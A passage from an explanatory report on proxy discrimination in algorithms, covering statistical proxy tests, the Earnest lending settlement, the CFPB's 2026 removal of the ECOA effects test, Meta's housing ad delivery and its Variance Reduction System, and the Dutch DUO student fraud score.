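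US courts have not treated hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two correlate strongly, and a lender may have a business necessity for using a genuine proxy. Datta and colleagues therefore have a human expert judge whether each proxy use they detect is acceptable.

The method requires access to the program's code, which applicants and outside critics rarely have. The two-way condition can also understate proxies that identify only a small part of a group. If 2% of a group share a surname that nobody else has, the name identifies those people as members with certainty, but its overall association with the group is weak because most members have other names. A model could use the surname to treat those people worse, and the surname would still register as only a weak proxy.

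### Sharma's test for revealing values

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that would detect such a surname. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

Sharma's test builds on a paper about EU law, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024). They distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which someone could recreate a protected attribute from a feature, from proxy use, and argue that an algorithm treats people differently on grounds of the attribute only if both are present. They also distinguish simple proxies (single features) from complex ones (sets of features). Sharma measures only the proxy capacity of single features.

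For each value or range of values of a feature, a lender calculates the share of people with that value who belong to a protected group. The feature is a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T. Using the same threshold for every group would be unfair to small groups. With a threshold of 95%, a feature is a proxy for a group that makes up half the population if one of its values is at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside. For a group that makes up 3%, the value would have to be at least 614 times as common.

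Sharma instead fixes the strength of the evidence, B, which is the likelihood ratio. For a group whose share of the population is π, multiplying the prior odds by B and converting the result back into a probability gives the threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the thresholds are

- for a group at half the population: 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 95%
- for a group at 3%: 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57) = 37%

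For the smaller group, a feature can therefore be a proxy even if 63% of the people with its most revealing value are outside the group. This standard makes sense if the concern is a rule that mainly affects one group, but it would be a poor way to decide whether someone can confidently identify an individual's race.

Sharma compared the test with correlation and other standard measures on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of which represented members of the group. One feature had a narrow range of values where about 91% of people belonged to the group, but its correlation with membership was only 0.02. Another was a yes/no feature that applied to 1% of people. Of those people, 92% belonged to the group, but the correlation was 0.19. Both correlations were too weak to draw attention to these values.

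The same problem appeared in the Adult income data. Mutual information is a common measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Being Asian or Pacific Islander had higher mutual information with having the US as a native country than with having China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test identified those three countries as proxies, but not the US.

Sharma acknowledges that features can pass the test separately and still reveal the group together. In the opening example, where a group made up 20% of a town, three features together raised the probability of membership to 87%. With B = 19, the threshold for that group is 83%, but each feature alone raises it only to 43% and so passes.

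The result also depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. In census data for California, 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the category "some other race", compared with about 12% of everyone in the data. Education therefore counts as a proxy if B = 3, which sets the threshold at 28%, but not if B = 19, which sets it at 72%.

Regulators have given lenders little guidance on which variables are acceptable. Sharma cites interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), who found that lenders combine human review with rough statistical checks and often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Sharma suggests that lenders look at features they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, when they choose B. The test would then be consistent with current practice, but it could not provide independent evidence that credit scores are acceptable.

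Lenders also rarely know applicants' race, so they usually estimate it, often with BISG. Sharma lowers the threshold to allow for errors in these estimates, but the correction fails for ZIP code because BISG uses the address. ZIP code, which is central to redlining, is therefore one of the hardest features to test this way.

### Adjusting a proxy instead of removing it

A lender that finds a proxy usually removes it and loses whatever else it predicted. Sharma suggests changing the feature instead. Length of credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also reveals age, since only older people can have a 40-year history. A lender could record every history longer than 15 years as 15 years. The longest histories would no longer identify the oldest applicants, but the lender could still distinguish a 2-year history from a 10-year one.

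Sharma's method automates this kind of change. A second model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each applicant from the other features, and the lender adds it to the proxy. The adjuster is trained to reduce the share of group members at the proxy's most revealing values, with a penalty for large corrections. It needs data on race for training, but not to process new applications.

In the artificial data, every proxy passed the test after adjustment. Where the proxy was a strong predictor of the outcome, including it unadjusted raised the final model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with removing it. The adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of this gain, depending on the type of adjuster and the strength of the proxy.

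In the California data, the final model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The results for education were:

| Version of the feature | Largest share of the group at any level | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The unchanged feature added only about 0.01 to an AUC of roughly 0.89, so removing it would again have reduced performance only slightly. The adjusted feature kept 77% of that gain and revealed much less about race. Adding random noise instead removed most of the gain and hid less about race than the adjustment did. Neither test used loan data.

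The adjustment may also remove little information, because the adjuster calculates its correction from other features that the final model receives too. If the adjuster cuts an applicant's credit history from 20 years to 12, a sufficiently flexible model could work out the correction of −8 from those other features and recover the 20. The adjusted feature reveals less about the group on its own, but combined with the rest of the application it may reveal as much as before, which could also help explain why so little accuracy is lost. Sharma does not claim that adjusted features comply with discrimination law, and notes that nobody has definitively established whether lenders may use race in this way while developing a model.

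### When proxies do most damage

The harm a proxy does depends partly on the model's training data. Ceccon and colleagues compared three faults in such data: too few records from a disadvantaged group, labels that make its members look worse than they were, and strong proxies for membership in the group. They tested the faults separately and together, across several data sets, models and measures of fairness.

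Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than people commonly assume. Label bias combined with proxies, as in the earlier hiring example, was far more harmful. Having few records from one group need not do much harm if the same features predict the outcome in both groups, since the model can learn the pattern from the larger one. The researchers combined ways of detecting each fault into a "data bias profile", which a developer can use to judge the risk of discrimination in a data set.

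This suggests that lenders may gain less from collecting more records on minority borrowers than from checking what their existing records measure. Past approvals are a poor label because they reflect any bias of the loan officers who made them. Repayment is a better label, but a lender observes it only for the applicants it accepted, on the terms it gave them.

### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, before the federal rule changed, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Disparate Impact Lives*). The case applied discrimination law to a correlated feature.

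Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college as the average rate at which its former students default on their loans. An applicant who had never missed a payment could therefore receive a lower score, and so a worse interest rate, because other people from the same college had defaulted.

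According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms. The document gives no figures for the difference. The attorney general alleged that each use of the variable violated ECOA and therefore the state's consumer protection law, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

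The model was a simple scorecard. People had chosen its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. Earnest allegedly had no firm procedure for checking whether they did, and designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the earlier decisions. If those decisions were biased, the later model had the combination of biased labels and proxies that Ceccon and colleagues found so harmful.

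Earnest was also accused of automatically rejecting, until June 2023, applicants who were not citizens and had no green card (US permanent residence). Staff allegedly chose the reason they gave rejected applicants from a menu that did not always include the educational variables, so some people received a wrong explanation. An applicant given a wrong explanation could not have discovered that their college's default rate had counted against them.

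Earnest denied the allegations. It agreed to stop using the default rate and a ranking of colleges in its models, drop the immigration rule, test its models every year and report to the attorney general. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether using the default rate was unlawful.

Under its legal theory, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office needed to show only that the default rate had a disproportionate effect without sufficient justification. It did not need to show that the rate was a proxy under any of the definitions above. The rate might well predict repayment among applicants of the same race, in which case it would not count as a proxy under the Federal Reserve's test. It might also not count as one under Sharma's test, unless colleges with certain default rates had a high enough concentration of Black or Hispanic applicants.

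### The end of the effects test

Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, had recognised that theory since 1977 as the "effects test". When a practice disadvantaged a group, the lender could defend it by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless less harmful means could reasonably meet that need just as well.

In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, proposed to abolish the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), adopted the proposal unchanged. It appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The rule followed an order by President Trump to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

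The CFPB's main argument is about ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to consequences. For example, the employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable". ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no similar phrase about consequences.

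Opponents reply that "on the basis of" can refer to effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that they point to the Supreme Court's use of the same words in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability in employment. They can also cite a Senate report on the 1976 amendments that describes courts as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB does not dispute that this history supports the opponents, but gives it less weight than the statute's text.

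The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Some lower courts have accepted them, while others have only assumed that they are possible. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first lawsuit over the rule in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer was writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the second case.

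### Why the definition of a proxy now matters

Under the revised commentary, the new rule still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A criterion that merely correlates with race is lawful under ECOA, however large its effect.

Before the new rule, a lender had to justify a criterion with a large racial effect whether or not anyone called it a proxy. Now the outcome can depend on whether the criterion counts as a proxy, which requires proof of intent. To bring the Earnest case under the new rule, the attorney general would have to show that the company used the default rate in order to disadvantage Black or Hispanic applicants. The settlement document describes an effect and a failure to test, but no such intent.

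The formal definitions can supply only part of that proof. If a feature predicts repayment solely through race, the lender has no obvious innocent reason for using it, so the Federal Reserve's test could help show that a stated reason is a pretext. Datta and colleagues' method could establish that a model really depends on the proxy. Sharma's could show that the lender could have noticed a revealing value. But training may select a proxy that nobody at the lender intended or noticed. A model that uses such a proxy falls outside the new wording, even if it disadvantages a group as much as a deliberate rule would.

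It is also unclear what happens when a lender tests its model, finds a proxy and keeps it. In the 1979 case on jobs for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished foreseeing an effect from wanting it, and upheld the preference although its effect on women was foreseeable. That was a constitutional case, and courts might read ECOA differently. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, and that statistical imbalances alone would not prove intentional discrimination. The CFPB declined to add either assurance to the rule and left the second question to the courts.

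This uncertainty gives lenders a reason not to look for proxies. Two firms that help lenders test for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the first lawsuit because they expect less demand for their services, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Some testing will probably continue, because the rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Mortgage lenders still face such claims, and Massachusetts could still bring a case like Earnest's under its own consumer protection law. Borrowers have the least protection when they use car loans, credit cards and other consumer credit in states that don't allow these claims.

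### Credit scores and lost accuracy

Lenders argue that they can legitimately base decisions on a feature that predicts repayment, even if groups differ in it. One industry group told the CFPB that lenders have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people of any race. Others said that fear of disparate-impact claims discourages new products. The CFPB agreed, and added that such claims lead lenders to consider race when designing policies, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender doing so, and that lending differs from university admissions because giving one applicant a loan does not take a place from another.

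Credit scores are the hardest case for critics because they differ clearly by race but also predict risk. Rice and Swesnik (2014) argue that credit scoring has a discriminatory impact and is not the best measure of risk. They place it within a divided credit market rooted in overt discrimination, subprime lending and the spread of fringe lenders in communities of colour. On this view, an accurate score may still carry past discrimination forward, because people who could borrow only on bad terms are more likely to have missed payments, which makes their next loan more expensive.

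That argument alone does not show that a lender should ignore the score. Suppose 1,000 applicants have an average default risk of 10%, and a feature separates them into 500 with a risk of 4% and 500 with a risk of 16%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 8% would lend to the first 500. Without the feature, it would treat all 1,000 as 10% risks and refuse them, including the low-risk borrowers in the group that removal was meant to help. If the lender's limit were 12%, removing the feature would instead increase the number of loans from 500 to 1,000, but more borrowers would default.

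Critics also doubt that credit scores explain all of the racial gap. Rouzer cites a finding by New York's attorney general that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. These factors therefore leave part of the gap unexplained, but this does not prove discrimination, because the applicants may differ in other ways.

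Accuracy is a much weaker defence for a lending model when another model predicts repayment about as well and refuses fewer Black applicants. Höltgen and Oliver's experiments suggest that such pairs of models are common, at least when one uses the protected attribute and the other does not. Under the effects test, a lender that kept the more harmful model risked liability, because the less harmful one would have met the same business need. Under the new rule, ECOA gives lenders no reason to look for the less harmful model.

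## Housing adverts on Facebook after protected attributes were removed

The Fair Housing Act covers adverts for homes as well as home loans. Facebook offers advertisers more than 1,000 options for choosing who sees an advert, and in 2016 ProPublica revealed that companies could use some of them to stop African Americans from seeing housing adverts. These options were themselves proxies, since Facebook assigned users an "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they liked and did not ask for their race.

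The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued Facebook in March 2018 and settled a year later. Facebook agreed that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer select people by age, sex or ZIP code. It also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, such as its current customers, and finds other users who resemble them. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, sex, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code, but it could still use profession, field of study and what people did online.

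### Similar audiences without the protected attributes

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Facebook's new Special Ad tool produced less skewed audiences than the older Lookalike tool. They built source lists of known make-up from the public voter records of New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's age and sex and, in North Carolina, race. From each list they made one audience with each tool. To measure sex and age, they showed both audiences the same advert for Google's search engine and took the results from Facebook's reports to advertisers.

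When everyone on the source list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the old tool's audience and 91.2% of the new tool's. When everyone on the list was a man, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% male, respectively. Switching from an all-male to an all-female list therefore raised women's share by about 95 percentage points with the old tool and by at least 86 with the new one. Removing sex and the other fields reduced the skew by at most about a tenth. The results for age were similar. Given a list of people aged 18 to 24, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22.

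Facebook does not report the race of an advert's audience, so the researchers worked it out from its estimates of how many people an advert could reach. In one example, an advert could reach 81,000 people a day from a list of 900,000 white voters. It could reach 397,000 people in a Lookalike audience, but only 360,000 if the researchers excluded the white voters on that list. The missing 37,000 meant that about 46% of the reachable white voters were in the Lookalike audience. They repeated this for Black voters and for the new tool:

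| Source list | Tool | Share of Black voters in the audience | Share of white voters in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test, the skew was slightly larger after Facebook removed the attributes. Among these voters, being in the Special Ad audience built from Black voters was a proxy for being Black, with a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with about 4 for the old tool. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old one's. Most people in these audiences were not in the voter records, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the evidence on race suggestive, not conclusive. The evidence on sex and age is much stronger because it covers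 everyone who saw the adverts.

Removing the attributes had so little effect because the tool is designed to find what people on a source list have in common. If the list contains only women, being a woman is one of the main things they share, and the software will find whatever online behaviour goes with that. The source list plays the same role as the biased hiring decisions in the earlier example, and months of browsing and clicking are a much stronger proxy than a postcode.

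Many real advertisers have mostly male or mostly female workforces or customers, though few would upload a list of only one sex. To imitate such a company, the researchers generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", which gave them a source list of about 11,000 Facebook employees. They showed a general job advert to the resulting Special Ad audience, and 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

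Sapiezynski and colleagues criticise the idea of removing protected attributes; they do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had proposed a rule to help companies defend a model against a disparate-impact claim. One defence was to show that the model predicted something legitimate and that none of its inputs was a close substitute for a protected attribute. Special Ad Audiences shows how a model could have no input that was a close substitute on its own and still produce an audience that was 91% female.

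### Skew that arises in delivery

Advertisers choose who can see an advert, and Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that this second step can skew the audience even when the advertiser has targeted everybody. Both the advert's content and its budget contributed to the skew.

The cause is an auction that Facebook runs each time it has space to show someone an advert. The advert with the highest total value wins:

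total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord bids $10 for a click, and the software predicts that 1.2% of women and 1.0% of men will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 12 cents for a woman and 10 cents for a man. If the best rival advert is worth 11 cents for either, this small difference in predicted interest means the landlord's advert wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men. Rival bids can also skew the audience, because an advertiser with a small budget will tend to miss whichever group other advertisers pay more to reach.

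Sapiezynski and colleagues found that this still happened with Special Ad Audiences. They showed different job adverts to the audience built from random phone numbers, which they expected to be roughly balanced. Women made up 72% of the people who saw an advert for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66% of those who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence.

The delivery results are weaker evidence about proxies than the results on source lists, because the skew in delivery may come partly from the protected attributes themselves. The 2019 settlement removed those attributes from the audience tool but not from the delivery system, and the US Justice Department later alleged that the delivery system used sex and race directly. The delivery results do show that a company can remove an attribute from one part of a system while another part still produces the same disparity.

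### The 2022 settlement

HUD had filed its own complaint in 2018, and the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta on 21 June 2022 in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's press release, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022), the complaint challenged the targeting options, the Lookalike and Special Ad tools, and the delivery system, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

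The two sides settled the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but accepted a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts by the end of the year. It also chose to end the tool for job and credit adverts, as Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. Under the settlement, Meta also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct the skew in delivery.

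VRS compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is those who have seen the advert in question. Meta counts impressions, meaning single displays of an advert, and works out each group's share of them. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. Suppose the shares are

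- eligible audience: 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% white, 10% other
- actual audience: 12% Black, 13% Hispanic, 65% white, 10% other

The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, so the variance is 10%, which means Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions between groups to make the two audiences match.

Meta uses the sex people state in their profiles. It estimates race with BISG, the method that combines surnames with census tables, using a person's ZIP code instead of their block. It counts someone as a member of a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds differentially private noise to the totals for each group, and does not store an estimate of any user's race.

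If the variance is too large, VRS changes the advert's bids. In the landlord's auction, multiplying the bid by 1.2 when the user is a man would raise the advert's value from 10 cents to 12 and beat the rival. But the part of the system that sets this multiplier does not receive the user's gender. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this part receives the latest noisy variance and a numerical summary of the user. It has learned from past data whether raising or lowering the bid for such a user is likely to reduce the variance.

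VRS therefore uses proxies on purpose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as using the protected attributes directly. Critics of removing protected attributes make the same point about harmful models. A supporter of VRS could reply that its aim is different, because it moves an audience back towards the one the advertiser chose without otherwise favouring any group.

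The 2019 settlement reduced the information about users that the software received, but the audiences stayed skewed. The 2022 settlement instead required Meta to estimate race, which it did not record, because nobody can measure a racial gap in an audience without some information about race. Sapiezynski and colleagues could test for racial skew only because North Carolina publishes the race of its voters. European law makes estimating race harder to justify.

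### Targets and results

The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. These set the share of housing adverts whose variance had to be within 10%, and the share that had to be within 5%. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. For adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), give these figures:

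| Attribute and limit | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, though the targets were slightly lower for adverts with at least 300 impressions. In mid-2024, about one in seven of the larger adverts still had a racial gap of more than 10%, and nearly a third had a gap of more than 5%.

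Guidehouse recalculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same results. This rules out arithmetic errors but doesn't show that the totals were right. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data, which Meta processed 30 times with fresh privacy noise each time. The average variance was 6.7% with noise and 5.0% without. With noise, 32.9% of the artificial adverts came within the 5% limit, compared with 54.2% without. For one advert, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although the underlying data never changed.

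Noise tends to make small gaps look larger because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. If the true gap is zero, any random error makes the measured gap larger than zero. Meta's reported results are therefore more likely to understate its compliance than to overstate it. Guidehouse identified exceptions, such as adverts with few impressions, where noise could make the results look better, but concluded that they did not change its verdict. Noise also affects VRS, which may sometimes correct a nonexistent gap or miss a real one.

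### Objections to the measure

The targets count impressions, but people benefit from seeing an advert at all. If an advert reaches too few men, Meta can close the gap by showing it again to men who have already seen it. Imana and colleagues point out that this satisfies the agreement without giving any more men the chance to rent the flat.

Meta can also close a gap by levelling down, or showing the advert less to the group that was ahead. If VRS multiplied the landlord's bid by 0.9 when the user is a woman, the advert's value would fall from 12 cents to 10.8 cents. It would then lose the auctions for women as well as those for men, so access would be equal but neither group would see the advert.

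Another weakness is that the targets give an advert with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. The final target allowed 19% of the larger adverts to exceed the 10% limit on race, so a company could meet it while leaving its biggest campaigns uncorrected. This is not evidence that Meta did so. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023) describes VRS as operating on all housing adverts.

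Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns with the same real advert, one with VRS and one without. VRS reduced the variance, which the compliance figures alone cannot prove because they include no adverts without it. But the adverts with VRS reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. VRS uses up an advert's budget by winning auctions the advert would otherwise lose, and Meta passes that cost on to the advertiser without reporting it. The researchers also tried a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost less, so the extra expense comes from Meta's design and is not necessary for fairness.

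The baseline VRS uses is also questionable. VRS compares the actual audience with the eligible one, so it does not count any skew in the advertiser's own choices. Meta's rules still allow some advertisers to upload customer lists. If a landlord uploads a list of tenants who are nearly all white and shows an advert only to them, the variance will be close to zero.

Estimating race also introduces errors. In the North Carolina test, BISG misclassified Black voters far more often than white ones. Meta's version is probably even less accurate, because it uses only surnames and ZIP codes, which cover larger, more mixed areas. The 50% cut-off also leaves people unclassified if their estimated probability doesn't reach 50% for any group. VRS could therefore balance an audience among the Black users it classifies correctly, many of whom live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, while Black users in mixed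 areas still see fewer housing adverts. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the cut-off, but accepted 50% as standard practice.

Meta has never accepted that its system was unlawful. When it launched VRS, however, Meta (2023) acknowledged the main argument against removal, which is that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an advert even without targeting by sex, age or ZIP code. It extended VRS to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require. It also proposed the privacy protections and the restriction to group totals, so that bias could be measured without labelling individual users by race.

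### After June 2026

The agreement was to last four years, until 27 June 2026. There is no public sign that the two sides extended it, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case dates from January 2025, and the last Guidehouse report it lists covers mid-2024.

During the agreement, the department had promised not to sue Meta again over the same allegations. It could now bring a case about Meta's later conduct, but President Trump's order against disparate-impact liability makes that less likely. Private groups can still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

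The limits on targeting have lasted longer. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars housing advertisers from choosing people by sex or ZIP code or using Lookalike Audiences, and fixes the age range at 18 to 65+. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta's help page still had special categories for housing, job and financial adverts in September. These rules restrict what advertisers can choose, so they don't address skew that arises in delivery. If Meta has switched VRS off, outsiders could detect this by running test adverts, as Imana and colleagues did.

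## Fraud checks on Dutch students

The Dutch education agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) used a score based on three facts about each student to decide whom to check for grant fraud. The score did not include ethnicity or nationality, but the government has since admitted that the result was indirect discrimination. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and before 2015 the difference was up to about €2,000 a year. DUO and the education ministry developed the score after press reports in 2009 that some students claimed the larger grant while living at home. DUO applied it to more than 350,000 students between 2012 and June 2023.

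### From points to a home visit

The score was a simple sum. A student got more points for

- a lower type of education, with vocational education (MBO) above higher professional education (HBO) and university last
- a shorter distance between the student's registered address and the parents' address
- a younger age

The total ran from 0 to 180. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), students with 60 points or more counted as high risk. If DUO did not know where the parents lived, the student's risk was "unknown" and the case had low priority.

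A DUO employee then worked through the list for a region, from the highest score down, and chose whom to visit. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the ministry, describes this desk research. Employees looked up details such as housemates and the floor area of the home. They skipped students who lived in student houses or care institutions, had a child, or lived with a partner. Being registered at a relative's address was a reason to visit, although the law allows students to live with an aunt or a brother and still claim the grant.

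Outside inspectors made the visits, and DUO decided based on their reports. A student who failed the check had to repay the difference and could be fined up to half that amount, or all of it for a second offence.

### Why the inputs were proxies

Dutch statistics describe people by where they and their parents were born. A student has a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. In February 2014 this was true of 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study by a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The share varied widely with two of the three inputs:

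| Group of students, 2014 | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| Lowest vocational levels (MBO 1–2) | 63.3% |
| University | 13.2% |
| Living 1 metre to 1 km from their parents | over 42% |
| Living 50 to 500 km from their parents | 11.1% |

The link with distance has a known social cause. PwC cites research by Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which found that the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents stay much closer to home when they move out than other young people do.

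The score gave more points to younger students, and 43% of students aged 25 or over had a non-European background. Age therefore lowered the scores of students with a migration background somewhat, but not enough to cancel the effect of education and distance.

The inputs also carried overlapping information about students' backgrounds. Being in MBO 1–2 multiplied the odds of a non-European background by about 6, and living within a kilometre of one's parents multiplied them by about 2.6. If the two inputs had been independent within each background group, 82% of students with both characteristics would have had a non-European background. The actual figure was 57.5%, because distance made hardly any difference among MBO 1–2 students.

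### Showing a disparity without ethnicity data

DUO had no record of students' origins, so nobody could directly count its visits by origin. Journalists from the broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico asked 32 lawyers about their clients. Of 376 students accused of lying about where they lived, 97% had an ethnic minority background, as DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. This finding led DUO to suspend the score, but it did not establish the score's effect. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who pay without contesting the accusation, and the score, the employees, the inspectors or real differences in misuse could each skew the group of accused students.

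PwC used neighbourhoods as a proxy for origin. It looked up the share of residents with a migration background around each student's address and compared students in neighbourhoods where the share was at least 40% with all other students. It then applied the "80% rule", a rule of thumb that US agencies have used since 1978, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's rate is less than 80% of the other's. The scoring stage broke the rule in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and the desk research broke it every year. PwC's figures for 2017 imply that employees selected about 42% of the students they looked at from neighbourhoods with many migrants and 33% of the others, a ratio of 0.78.

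This method understates a disparity by origin. Many people in such neighbourhoods have no migration background, and many people who have one live elsewhere. Mislabelling them shrinks the measured gap between groups, as randomised response does.

Better evidence came in May 2024. DUO had supplied its records to Statistics Netherlands and requested figures for 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20, or high-risk students selected for a visit. Statistics Netherlands returned only group totals by country of birth and origin, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit analysed the totals. Neither DUO nor the auditors learned any student's origin. The figures covered everyone with the grant on a given date, so they had no sampling error. However, students whose grandparents migrated count as Dutch, so the figures miss some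 people who may face discrimination.

Holstege and colleagues tested whether auditors could manage without even these totals. Their software sorted 214,599 students into clusters that differed as much as possible in the share rated high risk. That share was 50% in the worst-affected cluster and 19% and 3% in the other two. They then used the official figures to estimate that 41% of the worst-affected cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others.

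The software formed the clusters from the same three inputs as the score, so it was bound to find that students in vocational education who lived near their parents scored high. This was already clear from the formula. Only the official figures showed who those students were. The software can help an auditor decide which groups to examine, but proving discrimination by origin still requires some information about origin.

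### The score and the employees

The group sizes and percentages in Algorithm Audit's addendum give these rates for 2014:

| Outcome | Number of students | Non-European background | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score says high risk | 42,800 of 248,650 | 28% | 14% |
| Selected for a visit, if high risk | 2,400 of 42,800 | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Selected for a visit, if low risk | 640 of 171,810 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
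| Selected for a visit, all students | 3,180 of 248,650 | 3.7% | 0.6% |

The last row also includes 140 students whose risk was unknown. Algorithm Audit compares students with a non-European background only with those of Dutch origin, which gives similar ratios: 2.0 for the score, 5.5 for selection among high-risk students and 6.2 for selection overall.

If employees had selected the same share of each risk category as they actually did, but ignored everything related to origin when choosing students within it, 1.9% of students with a non-European background would have received a visit, compared with 1.1% of everyone else. The score alone would have produced a gap of about 0.7 percentage points. The actual gap was 3.1 points, so roughly three quarters of it arose in the manual selection.

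This calculation is a little unfair to the employees, because they started with the highest-scoring students, a larger share of whom had a non-European background. But that explains only part of the difference. Of the high-risk students whom employees selected, 73.9% had such a background, compared with 57.5% of MBO 1–2 students living within a kilometre of their parents, a group that scored near the top.

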